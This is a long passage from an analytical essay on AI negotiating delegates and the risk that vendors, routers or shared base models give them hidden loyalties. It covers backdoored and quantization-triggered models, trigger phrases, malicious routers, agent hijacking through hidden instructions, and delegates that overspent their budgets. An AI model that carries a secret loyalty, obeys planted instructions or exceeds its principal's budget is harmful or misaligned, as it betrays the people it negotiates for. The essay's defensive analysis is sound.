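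Two instances are better separated than law partners or estate agents in one way, which is that they don't communicate unless someone connects them. Kadiyali and colleagues learned from estate agents that agencies hold regular meetings to match buyers and sellers in-house, and that colleagues share information about their clients. But two instances of a captured model have the same secret loyalty and can act on it without communicating, whereas a bribed lawyer's partner may be honest. The vendor or the host may also be able to read both conversations. The comparison with a law firm therefore seems right, and if anything too favorable to the vendor. The estate agency data also support it, since the working paper found little difference between sales with one agent on both sides and sales with two agents from the same agency. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Real Estate Double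 Dipping by Agents Report* (2021), some state laws count both as dual agency.

None of this law automatically binds AI vendors. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain in their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that courts treat software as its user's instrument, and are unlikely to treat the company behind it as the user's legal agent because the user doesn't directly control the company. The duty of loyalty they propose would therefore need legislation. It would require companies to disclose commercial ties that could influence the AI agent, avoid steering users towards their own products or partners, use what the agent learns only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions.

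The brief mostly deals with conflicts between a company and its own user. Only its rule on data comes close to addressing a vendor that serves both sides. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare that rule to a lawyer's duty not to use one client's information for another's benefit, a duty the lawyer can breach without anyone losing money. A vendor that took no commissions and kept its clients' data apart could meet all four requirements while supplying both delegates. The brief also calls for counterparties to be able to verify which company deploys and controls an agent. If that record also named the model's vendor, it would serve the same purpose as the sealed lists.

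### Fees, delay and weaker delegates

Three delegates cost roughly three times as much to run as one. The extra fee hardly matters when the negotiation is over a house. On a $40 refund, though, a 5 per cent risk of a 1.3 per cent tilt costs less than three cents on average, so almost any extra fee is too much. Using the median also means waiting for the slowest of the three delegates in each round, and a captured delegate could stall until an offer expires unless the software sets a time limit.

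The largest cost is probably from using weaker delegates. Suppose one vendor's delegate gets the best terms and four rivals each do 1 per cent worse. Drawing among the five then costs an average of 0.8 per cent of the contract value. This is about twelve times the expected loss from capture, which is 5 per cent of 1.3 per cent, or 0.065 per cent. For routine purchases, a company would do better to stay with its best vendor, unless it fears a much larger tilt or an attacker who has singled it out. Taking the median has a similar drawback, since two mediocre delegates will outvote an excellent one.

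Reviewers also disagree in good faith, so a company must decide in advance how to handle disagreements. It might let the reviewer object once and then ask a person to choose. If people overrule the reviewer nine times out of ten, they will probably stop reading its objections. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since models from different vendors can make the same mistakes.

### The software that reaches every vendor

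A principal with several vendors often reaches them all through one piece of software, called a router, gateway or relay. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), routers appeal to developers because they manage the keys (passwords) for each vendor's service, switch to another model if one fails, lower costs and present every model in the same format. A router also reads everything that passes through it, and someone who controlled it could rewrite all three proposals before the software took their median. A 1 per cent chance of that would raise the total chance of losing control of the offer from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent.

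Such an attack hit LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router made by BerriAI, on 24 March 2026, when someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The malicious versions searched the user's machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to an outside address. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the developers used, as does an advisory posted by Openwall (2026). BerriAI says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, says a few hours. Installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malicious code. Users of the official container image were not affected because it fixed the exact version of every package it needed.

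Within weeks, a second, unrelated flaw let attackers read and possibly change the router's database without a valid key. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it days after it became public. There is no sign that anyone used either flaw to bias a negotiation. But many firms ran LiteLLM on their own machines, so self-hosting the router is not a complete defence.

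Routers run by strangers are riskier. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought from online storefronts and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, and 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Two attacked only under certain conditions, which makes them harder to catch, just as a narrow secret loyalty is harder to catch.

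A buyer who pays for three vendors' models through a cheap relay can't be sure of getting three different models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 commercial relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model. These differences don't prove that a relay had swapped the model, since altered settings or instructions could also cause them, and some disappeared on retesting. The study confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers to harmless coding requests, but four relays returned requests to use tools although the researchers had disabled tools. In a delegate, such a request might send an offer or sign a contract, so the principal's own program should check permission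 before carrying it out.

The simplest remedy is to connect to each vendor directly, which means maintaining three connections instead of one. For principals who need a router, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running it inside a sealed part of the processor whose code the client can verify before sending anything. Only that part handles readable text, and in the paper's own tests it blocked all four kinds of attack and added little delay. Liu and colleagues suggest client-side defences, including a gate that blocks any action the client's rules don't allow and a log that nobody can edit later. Neither paper's defences help if a vendor has biased the answer before it reaches the router.

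## Checking whether vendors are independent of one another

Two vendors can fail a principal together because their models make the same unintentional errors, or because one actor has captured both. Either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as a single problem.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found that when 27 programmers at two American universities wrote the same program separately, their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Yet anyone who wanted to plant a fault in all the programs would have had to corrupt all 27 programmers. By contrast, Amazon rents out models made by Anthropic, Meta and Mistral through its Bedrock service. Even if those models never made the same mistake, a corrupt operator at Amazon could in principle alter the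 answers of all of them.

In the house sale, suppose the buyer's delegate agrees to $233,000 and a reviewer from a second vendor approves. Both models may overvalue new kitchens, or the seller may control both. Comparing the models' ordinary mistakes could reveal that they share a bias about kitchens, but it would reveal little about whether the seller controls them, because a captured model can answer ordinary questions normally.

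Shared mistakes still help someone who has captured only the negotiating delegate. If most models overlook a missing promise to repair the roof, the captor can make the delegate leave that promise out, and a loyal reviewer will probably not notice.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, the study measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so two good models did not count as similar merely because both were usually right. Pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13 per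 cent for random guesses. On HELM, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.

Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more. On Hugging Face, having the same developer and having the same architecture each added about 7 points, and the same gain in accuracy added about 5. A principal who picks the two vendors with the most accurate models may therefore be picking two whose models err together unusually often.

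Kim and colleagues also had leading models grade the other models' answers. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too, and underrated better ones. Some judges were especially generous to models from their own developer. A reviewer from a second vendor is likely to approve some of the negotiator's mistakes because it would have made them too, and to object to some good moves that it would not have made.

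Being different is not enough reason to choose a weak reviewer. In a simulated labour market, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several developers, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

Exam questions are rather far from bargaining. In a third test, which came closer, 20 models from five developers rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted particular jobs. The correlation between two models' departures from the human ratings averaged about 0.65. But every model was compared with the same human ratings, so whenever a human gave an odd score, all the models seemed to make the same error.

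Jo and colleagues' reanalysis removed much of this agreement by accounting for question difficulty, but they also found that the method can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent because the method attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other developers' models, some of which could answer those questions. In the Hugging Face data, models still clustered roughly by developer, which the researchers take as evidence of real similarity. They could not determine whether the similarity in the HELM data was real. They recommend choosing a baseline based on a theory of how models behave, then checking whether other reasonable baselines give the same result.

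This dispute is less important to a principal choosing a reviewer than to someone looking for a hidden link between vendors. If the negotiator and the reviewer both miss a bad clause, the principal loses the same amount whether the clause was hard to spot or the models had similar training. The principal should measure how often the reviewer misses bad clauses that the negotiator also missed, on contracts like their own. Someone looking for a hidden link has more reason to care about the baseline, because two unrelated models can fail on the same hard question.

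Forecasting is closer to a reviewer's task of estimating what a house will be worth. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. All three models also overestimated the likelihood of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

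The correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who each give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though they share no bias. The models are also old now. But the models do share a bias towards "yes", and a reviewer with the same bias would not correct the negotiator's. The human forecasters on Metaculus were much more accurate than any of the three models, so for an important prediction, a knowledgeable person may give a better second opinion than another vendor's model.

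Some of the similarity comes from the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a Llama base model to write metaphors, but left out any about the five topics they planned to test. The model still returned to favourites such as time being a river. They then added one example in which time was a sandwich, and "river" remained the most common answer, at 48 per cent. The model took up the sandwich metaphor only when they repeated the example five to seven times among roughly a thousand others. This suggests that two delegates customised from the same base model may still share many of its habits, which would make one a poor reviewer of the other.

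Models can also share values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In English, all the models favoured secular over traditional values, and self-expression over economic and physical security. The models' answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. A religious community negotiating over a sacred valley could therefore hire a reviewer from a second vendor and find that it neglects the same concerns as the negotiator.

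Asking one model for varied answers worked better than adding models. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values in 15 per cent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for four answers representing diverse values, this rose to 60 per cent. A community could get more varied advice from a single vendor this way, but whoever captured that vendor would control all four answers.

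### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system follows the majority. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

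Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry, forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which was unsafe because the computer's precision was limited.

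Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, objected that the students had not really used it. His *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) describes the method as including rules that isolate the teams and requirements that make their work differ. He and his colleagues considered the students' process casual and the problem too small. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

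Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They had isolated their programmers as the critics had, at two universities 3,000 miles apart. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion even though one of the critics had taken part. Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument, since the critics had not published how often their own programs failed together.

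Voting can still help when failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's figures, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only one or two. Three vendors may likewise be much better than one but far worse than we would predict by assuming independence.

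Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1980s specification to programming agents from five vendors. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* by Shape of Code (2026), the agents wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million further tests, two or more of the Pascal programs failed together 426 times, although independent failures would have produced about 6. The Rust programs had 424 joint failures, with about 6 expected, and the Python programs had 424, with about 57 expected. Using different vendors did not make the programs independent. However, the specification has been public for decades, so the agents may also have learned from the same old solutions.

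Testing can show that vendors fail together too often, but it can't prove that they almost never do. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Nobody could confirm by testing that the chance of five vendors all being captured is 3 in 10 million.

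### How many opinions several vendors are worth

Suppose *n* vendors each estimate a fair price for a house. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two vendors' errors is *r*. The variance of their average estimate is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*k*. If we set the two equal, we get

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

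the effective number of independent opinions. Five vendors at *r* = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Average correlation | 2 vendors | 3 vendors | 5 vendors | 10 vendors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of vendors never exceeds 1/*r*, no matter how many a principal adds. If each estimate has a standard deviation of $3,000, the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about $1,300. If the estimates are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is still about $2,300.

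The formula assumes that the vendors are equally accurate, that their errors average out to zero, and that the principal takes a plain average. If every model values houses $1,000 too high, the average will also be $1,000 too high. In the formula, *r* is a correlation between numerical errors, so one can't enter the 60 per cent agreement from HELM as *r* = 0.6. The formula does not apply to a majority vote or a median, although correlated errors weaken those too.

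The effective number measures how accurate the vendors' honest estimates are, not how hard the vendors are to capture. Five vendors that count as 1.7 opinions may have separate staff, owners and machines, so an attacker would still have to capture three of them to control their median price. Conversely, five vendors with uncorrelated errors could all rent from the same cloud, where one breach might capture them all.

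### Six links through which one actor could reach several vendors

Vendors are most directly linked when their models share base weights. The Tülu 3 models studied by Fortier and colleagues are built on Meta's Llama 3.1, while the OLMo 3 models, from the same institute, were trained from scratch. If someone had hidden a loyalty in Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 might have inherited it, but OLMo 3 would not have. Further training might remove the loyalty, but the persistence of the river metaphor is a reason not to count on that.

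A vendor can also train its model on another model's output. In January 2025, DeepSeek released smaller models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1. Each of these models therefore depends on two companies, and a bias in R1's answers could have spread to them without Alibaba or Meta being involved.

The bias need not be visible in those answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when the two were built on different base models. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, when two models start from the same parameters, a small step of training one on the other's output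 moves the first closer to the second.

This limit is reassuring for a principal whose vendors trained their base models separately, because a hidden preference probably won't pass between those models through innocent-looking data. But if a captured model writes a thousand sample negotiations in which the buyer visibly gives in to one developer, a model of any origin trained on them could learn to do the same.

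A shared cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock runs models from several companies under one operator. Amazon says the companies that made the models cannot see what Bedrock's customers write. That protects a buyer's reservation value from a captured vendor, but the buyer has to trust Amazon instead. A principal who wants three independent proposals should therefore not rent all three models through Bedrock, even though a single account is more convenient.

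Investors connect some of the largest rival vendors. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI when it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and The New York Times reported in March 2025 that the stake was 14 per cent, with no voting rights or board seat. An investor like that can't order an engineer to change a prompt, so this link is probably weaker than a shared cloud provider. The link matters more when the investor also runs the vendor's machines, as Google and Amazon do for Anthropic.

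Vendors in the same jurisdiction answer to the same government. In June 2013, the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, a US National Security Agency programme that obtained users' data from nine American internet companies, including the rivals Microsoft, Google and Apple. The companies said they provided data only when the law required it. PRISM collected messages and did not change how any product behaved, so it is a closer precedent for a delegate leaking a reservation value than for one tilting an offer. Choosing vendors in two countries helps less if their intelligence services cooperate, as the CIA and West Germany's BND did over Crypto AG.

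Finally, vendors may share a testing contractor. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models could help with hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited its work when they released models in 2025, and its tests figured in 2026 incidents involving Meta and Google. There is no sign that anyone at Irregular has biased a model, and testers usually can't change the models they test. But a contractor that works for several vendors may learn their models' weaknesses before the public does, and so could an intruder who broke into its systems. Two vendors' test results may also come from the same contractor, in which case they give a principal less assurance than independent tests would.

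### Which links public records reveal

| Shared link | Where a principal can look | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Descriptions and licences of open-weight models | The model behind a brand or a closed service |
| Another model's output | Vendors' technical reports | Copying without permission |
| Cloud | Vendors' lists of subcontractors that handle customer data | The machines used in training |
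| Investors | Stock-exchange filings, company registers, court papers | Small private stakes and side agreements |
| Jurisdiction | Company registers and terms of service | Secret government orders |
| Testing contractors | Safety reports on new models | Confidential contracts and the access they give |

A principal can usually check a vendor's jurisdiction, main investors and main cloud providers in an afternoon. Training on another vendor's model output is the hardest link to find. Most large vendors forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so a company that does this has a reason not to disclose it.

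Comparing models' wrong answers can reveal undisclosed links between vendors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models. Such agreement would justify asking both vendors whether one model was built on the other, though a mistake in the leaderboard's data could also explain it. A principal can run a similar test by giving two delegates a few hundred hard questions with known answers. If their wrong answers differ, the models probably don't have identical weights, but they could still share a cloud or an owner.

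Common base weights or a common host are a greater concern than a common minority investor or tester, because whoever controls the weights or the host can change what several delegates do. This is the kind of common cause that kept the chance of total capture at 1 per cent however many vendors the principal added. When taking a median, a principal should count two delegates with either of these links as one vendor. Avoiding a common minority investor or tester may not be worth accepting a much weaker delegate. If the records don't show a vendor's base model or hosts, the principal can ask the vendor to state them in the contract and to give notice before changing them. A vendor could lie, but an honest answer might reveal that the second delegate runs on the same model as the first.

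## Running and fine-tuning an open-weight delegate oneself

A principal who doesn't want to rely on a vendor's word can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The vendor then can't change the delegate, read its instructions or learn the principal's reservation value. But the base model is still as its developer trained it, and the principal now has to run and guard it.

### From choosing a model to the first test

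The principal's choice of model determines which developer's training it has to trust. This choice doesn't prevent any form of capture by itself, but it can avoid a base model developed by a counterparty's ally. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also owns the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, so a shop that buys from merchants there may prefer another developer's model. Most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but not the training data. Kapoor and colleagues mention an exception, the nonprofit AI2, which also publishes its data and code, though its models are less capable. They also expect companies such as Meta and Google to use their licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, so the principal should read the licence before choosing a model.

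Next, the principal verifies the file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. They compare it with the hash the developer published and with the hashes of other people's downloaded copies. A match rules out tampering by the download site. It also rules out the principal having been given a special version, which a client of a hosted service could hardly detect. It does not show that the developer trained the model honestly.

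Large models usually need compressing to fit on affordable machines, and compression can invalidate a check done beforehand. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once compressed. A principal should therefore compress the model themselves instead of downloading a stranger's compressed copy, and test the version that will negotiate.

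The third step is to host the model on a machine with no internet connection except through a small program that passes offers and messages back and forth. This keeps the reservation value from the vendor and stops outsiders from rewriting the prompt or the messages in transit. If the principal rents the machine, its operator could still read or alter what runs on it, unless the processor has a sealed part like the one proposed for routers. Attackers can also get in through the surrounding software, as the LiteLLM attack showed, so the principal should fix the exact version of every package.

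Freezing the version means keeping the same file, prompt and settings until the principal decides to change them. In September 2026, a month after launching Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba released a new snapshot with further training for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). A hosted service can move its clients to a new snapshot overnight, but someone running their own copy can test it first. Freezing prevents silent updates, including a malicious update that someone reverses before anyone investigates. However, the delegate also keeps its known weaknesses until the principal replaces it.

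The principal then tests the delegate by running the same simulated negotiation many times and changing only the other party's name. If prices vary with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, about 230 runs with each name give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.3 per cent difference in average price. This can catch a loyalty to any party the principal thinks to name. However, Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker can make a hidden behaviour depend on two triggers at once, so testing either one alone would not reveal it. A principal who wants to fine-tune the model should run these tests both before and after, to see what the training changed.

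### What remains in the weights

Censorship in DeepSeek's models shows how a developer's influence can survive self-hosting. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the models in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the censorship appeared to be built into the model, not added by an external filter, because it persisted when the weights ran locally. A secret loyalty in the weights would also persist. Choosing a larger model may increase this risk. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones more quickly learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data.

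Still, whoever planted the loyalty has less control over a downloaded model than over a hosted one. They can't see reservation values, add a beneficiary after the release or remove the loyalty when somebody gets suspicious. If someone discovers a bias two years later, anyone who kept the weights can examine the same delegate that did the negotiating.

The captor could get around part of this by planting a trigger phrase and selling it later. A developer who bought the phrase could put it in a message to every house buyer's delegate. To guard against this, the buyer's program could pass on only prices and standard terms, or have a second model reword each message. Rewording would remove an exact phrase but not a trigger such as the developer's name, which the delegate may need to know.

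If everyone downloads the same model, the concentration returns. A model that runs 40 per cent of delegates is used in the same number of negotiations whether it is downloaded or hosted. The choice of developers is also narrow. All ten models that a recent bargaining test classed as open-weight came from four Chinese companies, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A principal who combined models from two of these companies would still rely on developers under the same government.

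### How much bargaining skill it costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing. CAISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

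General capability is only a rough guide to bargaining skill. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining directly by having 18 models each run simulated online shops for a year, five times. The models bought stock from simulated suppliers. Fixed rules determined each supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only put them into words, so no buyer could talk a supplier below its hidden minimum. Suppliers conceded less to buyers that conceded quickly.

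The study scored each purchase from an honest supplier by the share of the bargaining range the buyer kept. In one example, an item that shops could resell for ¥199.75 had a hidden minimum price of ¥101.27, leaving a range of ¥98.48. A buyer who paid the minimum would score 1, and one who paid the resale price 0. The table applies some of the models' average scores to this item.

| Delegate | Share of the range kept | Price paid for the item |
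|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed, best of all) | 0.811 | ¥120 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (best open-weight) | 0.713 | ¥130 |
| GLM-5.2, high reasoning setting (open-weight) | 0.693 | ¥132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 0.672 | ¥134 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight, worst of all) | 0.596 | ¥141 |
| Accepting the first quote | 0.50 | ¥150 |

Self-hosting weakens a principal's bargaining less than the gap between the best and worst models suggests. The best open-weight model, Qwen, came fourth of the 18, and its score equals the average of the eight closed models. A principal who switched to it from GPT-5.6 Sol would have bargained slightly better, while one who switched from Claude Opus 4.7 would have lost about a tenth of the score range.

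The size of this loss depends on the width of the range. For the shop's item, it raises the price by 8 per cent. In the house sale, where the range is only $10,000, it is $980, or 0.4 per cent of the price. This is much less than the $3,000 tilt, but the buyer would lose it every time, whereas a 5 per cent risk of the tilt costs $150 on average. A house buyer who would otherwise use the best closed model therefore needs a stronger reason to self-host than that risk of capture.

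The ranking warrants caution for several reasons. Fan and colleagues work for Alibaba or with its Qwen team, and they themselves sorted the models into open and closed. They counted Qwen3.7-Max as open, although The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, describes its successor as the first model of that class with public weights. They also tested a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, which may bargain differently from the version people can download. With only five runs per model, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen is a little over twice its standard error. The models also chose their own suppliers, and abandoned talks did not count against them.

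GLM-5.2 kept 0.693 of the range at its high reasoning setting but only 0.632 at the maximum, so the extra reasoning didn't help it bargain. Another weakness was accepting opening quotes, which Kimi K2.6 did most often and the three best bargainers never did. A principal could prevent this without changing the model by adding a short program that refuses the first quote.

A good bargainer also has to avoid dishonest suppliers, which made up about a quarter of those in the simulation. Opus 4.7 spent 0.12 per cent of its purchasing money with them, GLM-5.2 at the high setting 2 per cent, Qwen 6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 18 per cent. These shares varied widely between runs. They suggest that neither open nor closed models are reliably safer, and that a principal should test how well a delegate avoids fraud separately from how well it negotiates price.

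Earlier evidence suggests that a weak delegate harms sellers more than buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 vehicles, electronic devices and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The researchers tested each buyer with five budgets, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, whereas changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

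Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the same study's results in money. Buyers with weaker delegates paid about 2 per cent more than when the delegates were equally matched, and sellers with weaker delegates lost up to 14 per cent of their profit. But the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well as the most profitable seller, GPT-4.1, earning 12 times as much profit as GPT-3.5 compared with GPT-4.1's 13.3 times. The small models that fit on an ordinary computer did worse. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

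Some delegates also exceeded their budgets. One whose user hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone bought it for $900. Even within budget, delegates with more to spend tended to settle sooner and get smaller discounts, although their instructions were to get the lowest price. That is another reason to keep the reservation value in a separate program, even if the delegate is loyal.

### Hijacking and guarding one's own server

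A counterparty can also attack a loyal delegate by hiding instructions in a message or an attachment, which security researchers call agent hijacking. CAISI tests for it with AgentDojo, which was developed at ETH Zurich and simulates workplaces, travel services, Slack channels and banks. The testers give the agent an ordinary task and hide a harmful instruction in the material it has to read. In an early test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a new one designed for that model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the testers used weak attacks.

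CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading American models. In a later post, CAISI confirmed that DeepSeek's models were still more vulnerable. But open weights alone can't explain the difference, since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model.

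Newer open models may resist hijacking better, although test results conflict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. In July 2026, F5, a security company, gave the same model only 47 on its own index, against 81 for a Qwen3.5 model and 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5's index also covers jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content), which matter little in a price negotiation. A principal choosing between GLM and Qwen would learn more by hiding instructions in a few hundred of their own sample contracts and seeing which model follows them.

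A seller who knows which open-weight model the buyer uses can also download a copy and try thousands of messages on it until one makes it concede. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to find strings of text that overrode the models' safety training, and many of the strings also worked on closed models. A self-hosting principal should therefore not tell counterparties which model they use. Fine-tuning might make a message found this way less effective, but the principal shouldn't count on it, since such attacks can carry over even between different companies' models.

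The server also needs protection, because an intruder can read the reservation value, edit the prompt or replace the model file. American and British government agencies tested whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI, could carry out a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, they concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial access. It reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A farm's or village council's server could easily be as weakly defended as the systems the agencies described.

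Open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability by six or seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so an attacker can use roughly what closed models could do half a year ago, with no vendor to stop them. A large vendor has a security team to defend against such attacks. For a principal with one part-time administrator, self-hosting may replace a small risk of capture at the vendor with a larger risk of a break-in to their own system.

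### What one deployment would cost

Suppose a company with a hundred supplier negotiations a year wants to run Qwen3.8-Max on its own premises. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Only 95 billion are active at a time, which makes the model faster, but all of them have to be available. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 4.8 terabytes, and even at 4 bits they need 1.2. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight AI processors, has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, enough for one compressed copy with some working space.

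We assume the server costs $450,000 and lasts four years, which comes to $112,500 a year. It draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, and we allow $35,000 a year for electricity, cooling and space. Half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds $100,000. The total is about $247,500 a year, or $2,475 per negotiation at 100 negotiations a year.

The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its largest AI model yet with 2.4 trillion parameters* gives the price of Alibaba's hosted version of the same model as $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $6 per million of output. A negotiation of 20 exchanges, each with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, would cost 52 cents. Self-hosting costs nearly 5,000 times as much for the same bargaining skill. It removes only part of the risk of capture in the earlier examples, which causes an average loss of 0.065 per cent. Even if it removed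 all of that risk, it would save money only on contracts averaging at least about $3.8 million.

Renting is cheaper for occasional use. At $4 an hour per processor, eight processors cost $32 an hour, so a hundred negotiations of two hours each cost $6,400. Adding $20,000 for a tenth of an engineer's time brings the total to $26,400, or $264 per negotiation, but renting again requires trusting the machine's operator. The cheapest option is a model with about 32 billion parameters, which can be compressed to fit on a single graphics card costing a few thousand dollars. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it would bargain worse than larger models in the same family, but it might be good enough to review another delegate's draft.

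### What fine-tuning can teach

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples or rewards that the principal chooses. A community might collect a thousand sample negotiations in which the delegate gives up money to protect a burial ground and refuses to trade access to it for anything. Training on these samples adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. *Loyal Agents* made models more loyal with this kind of training.

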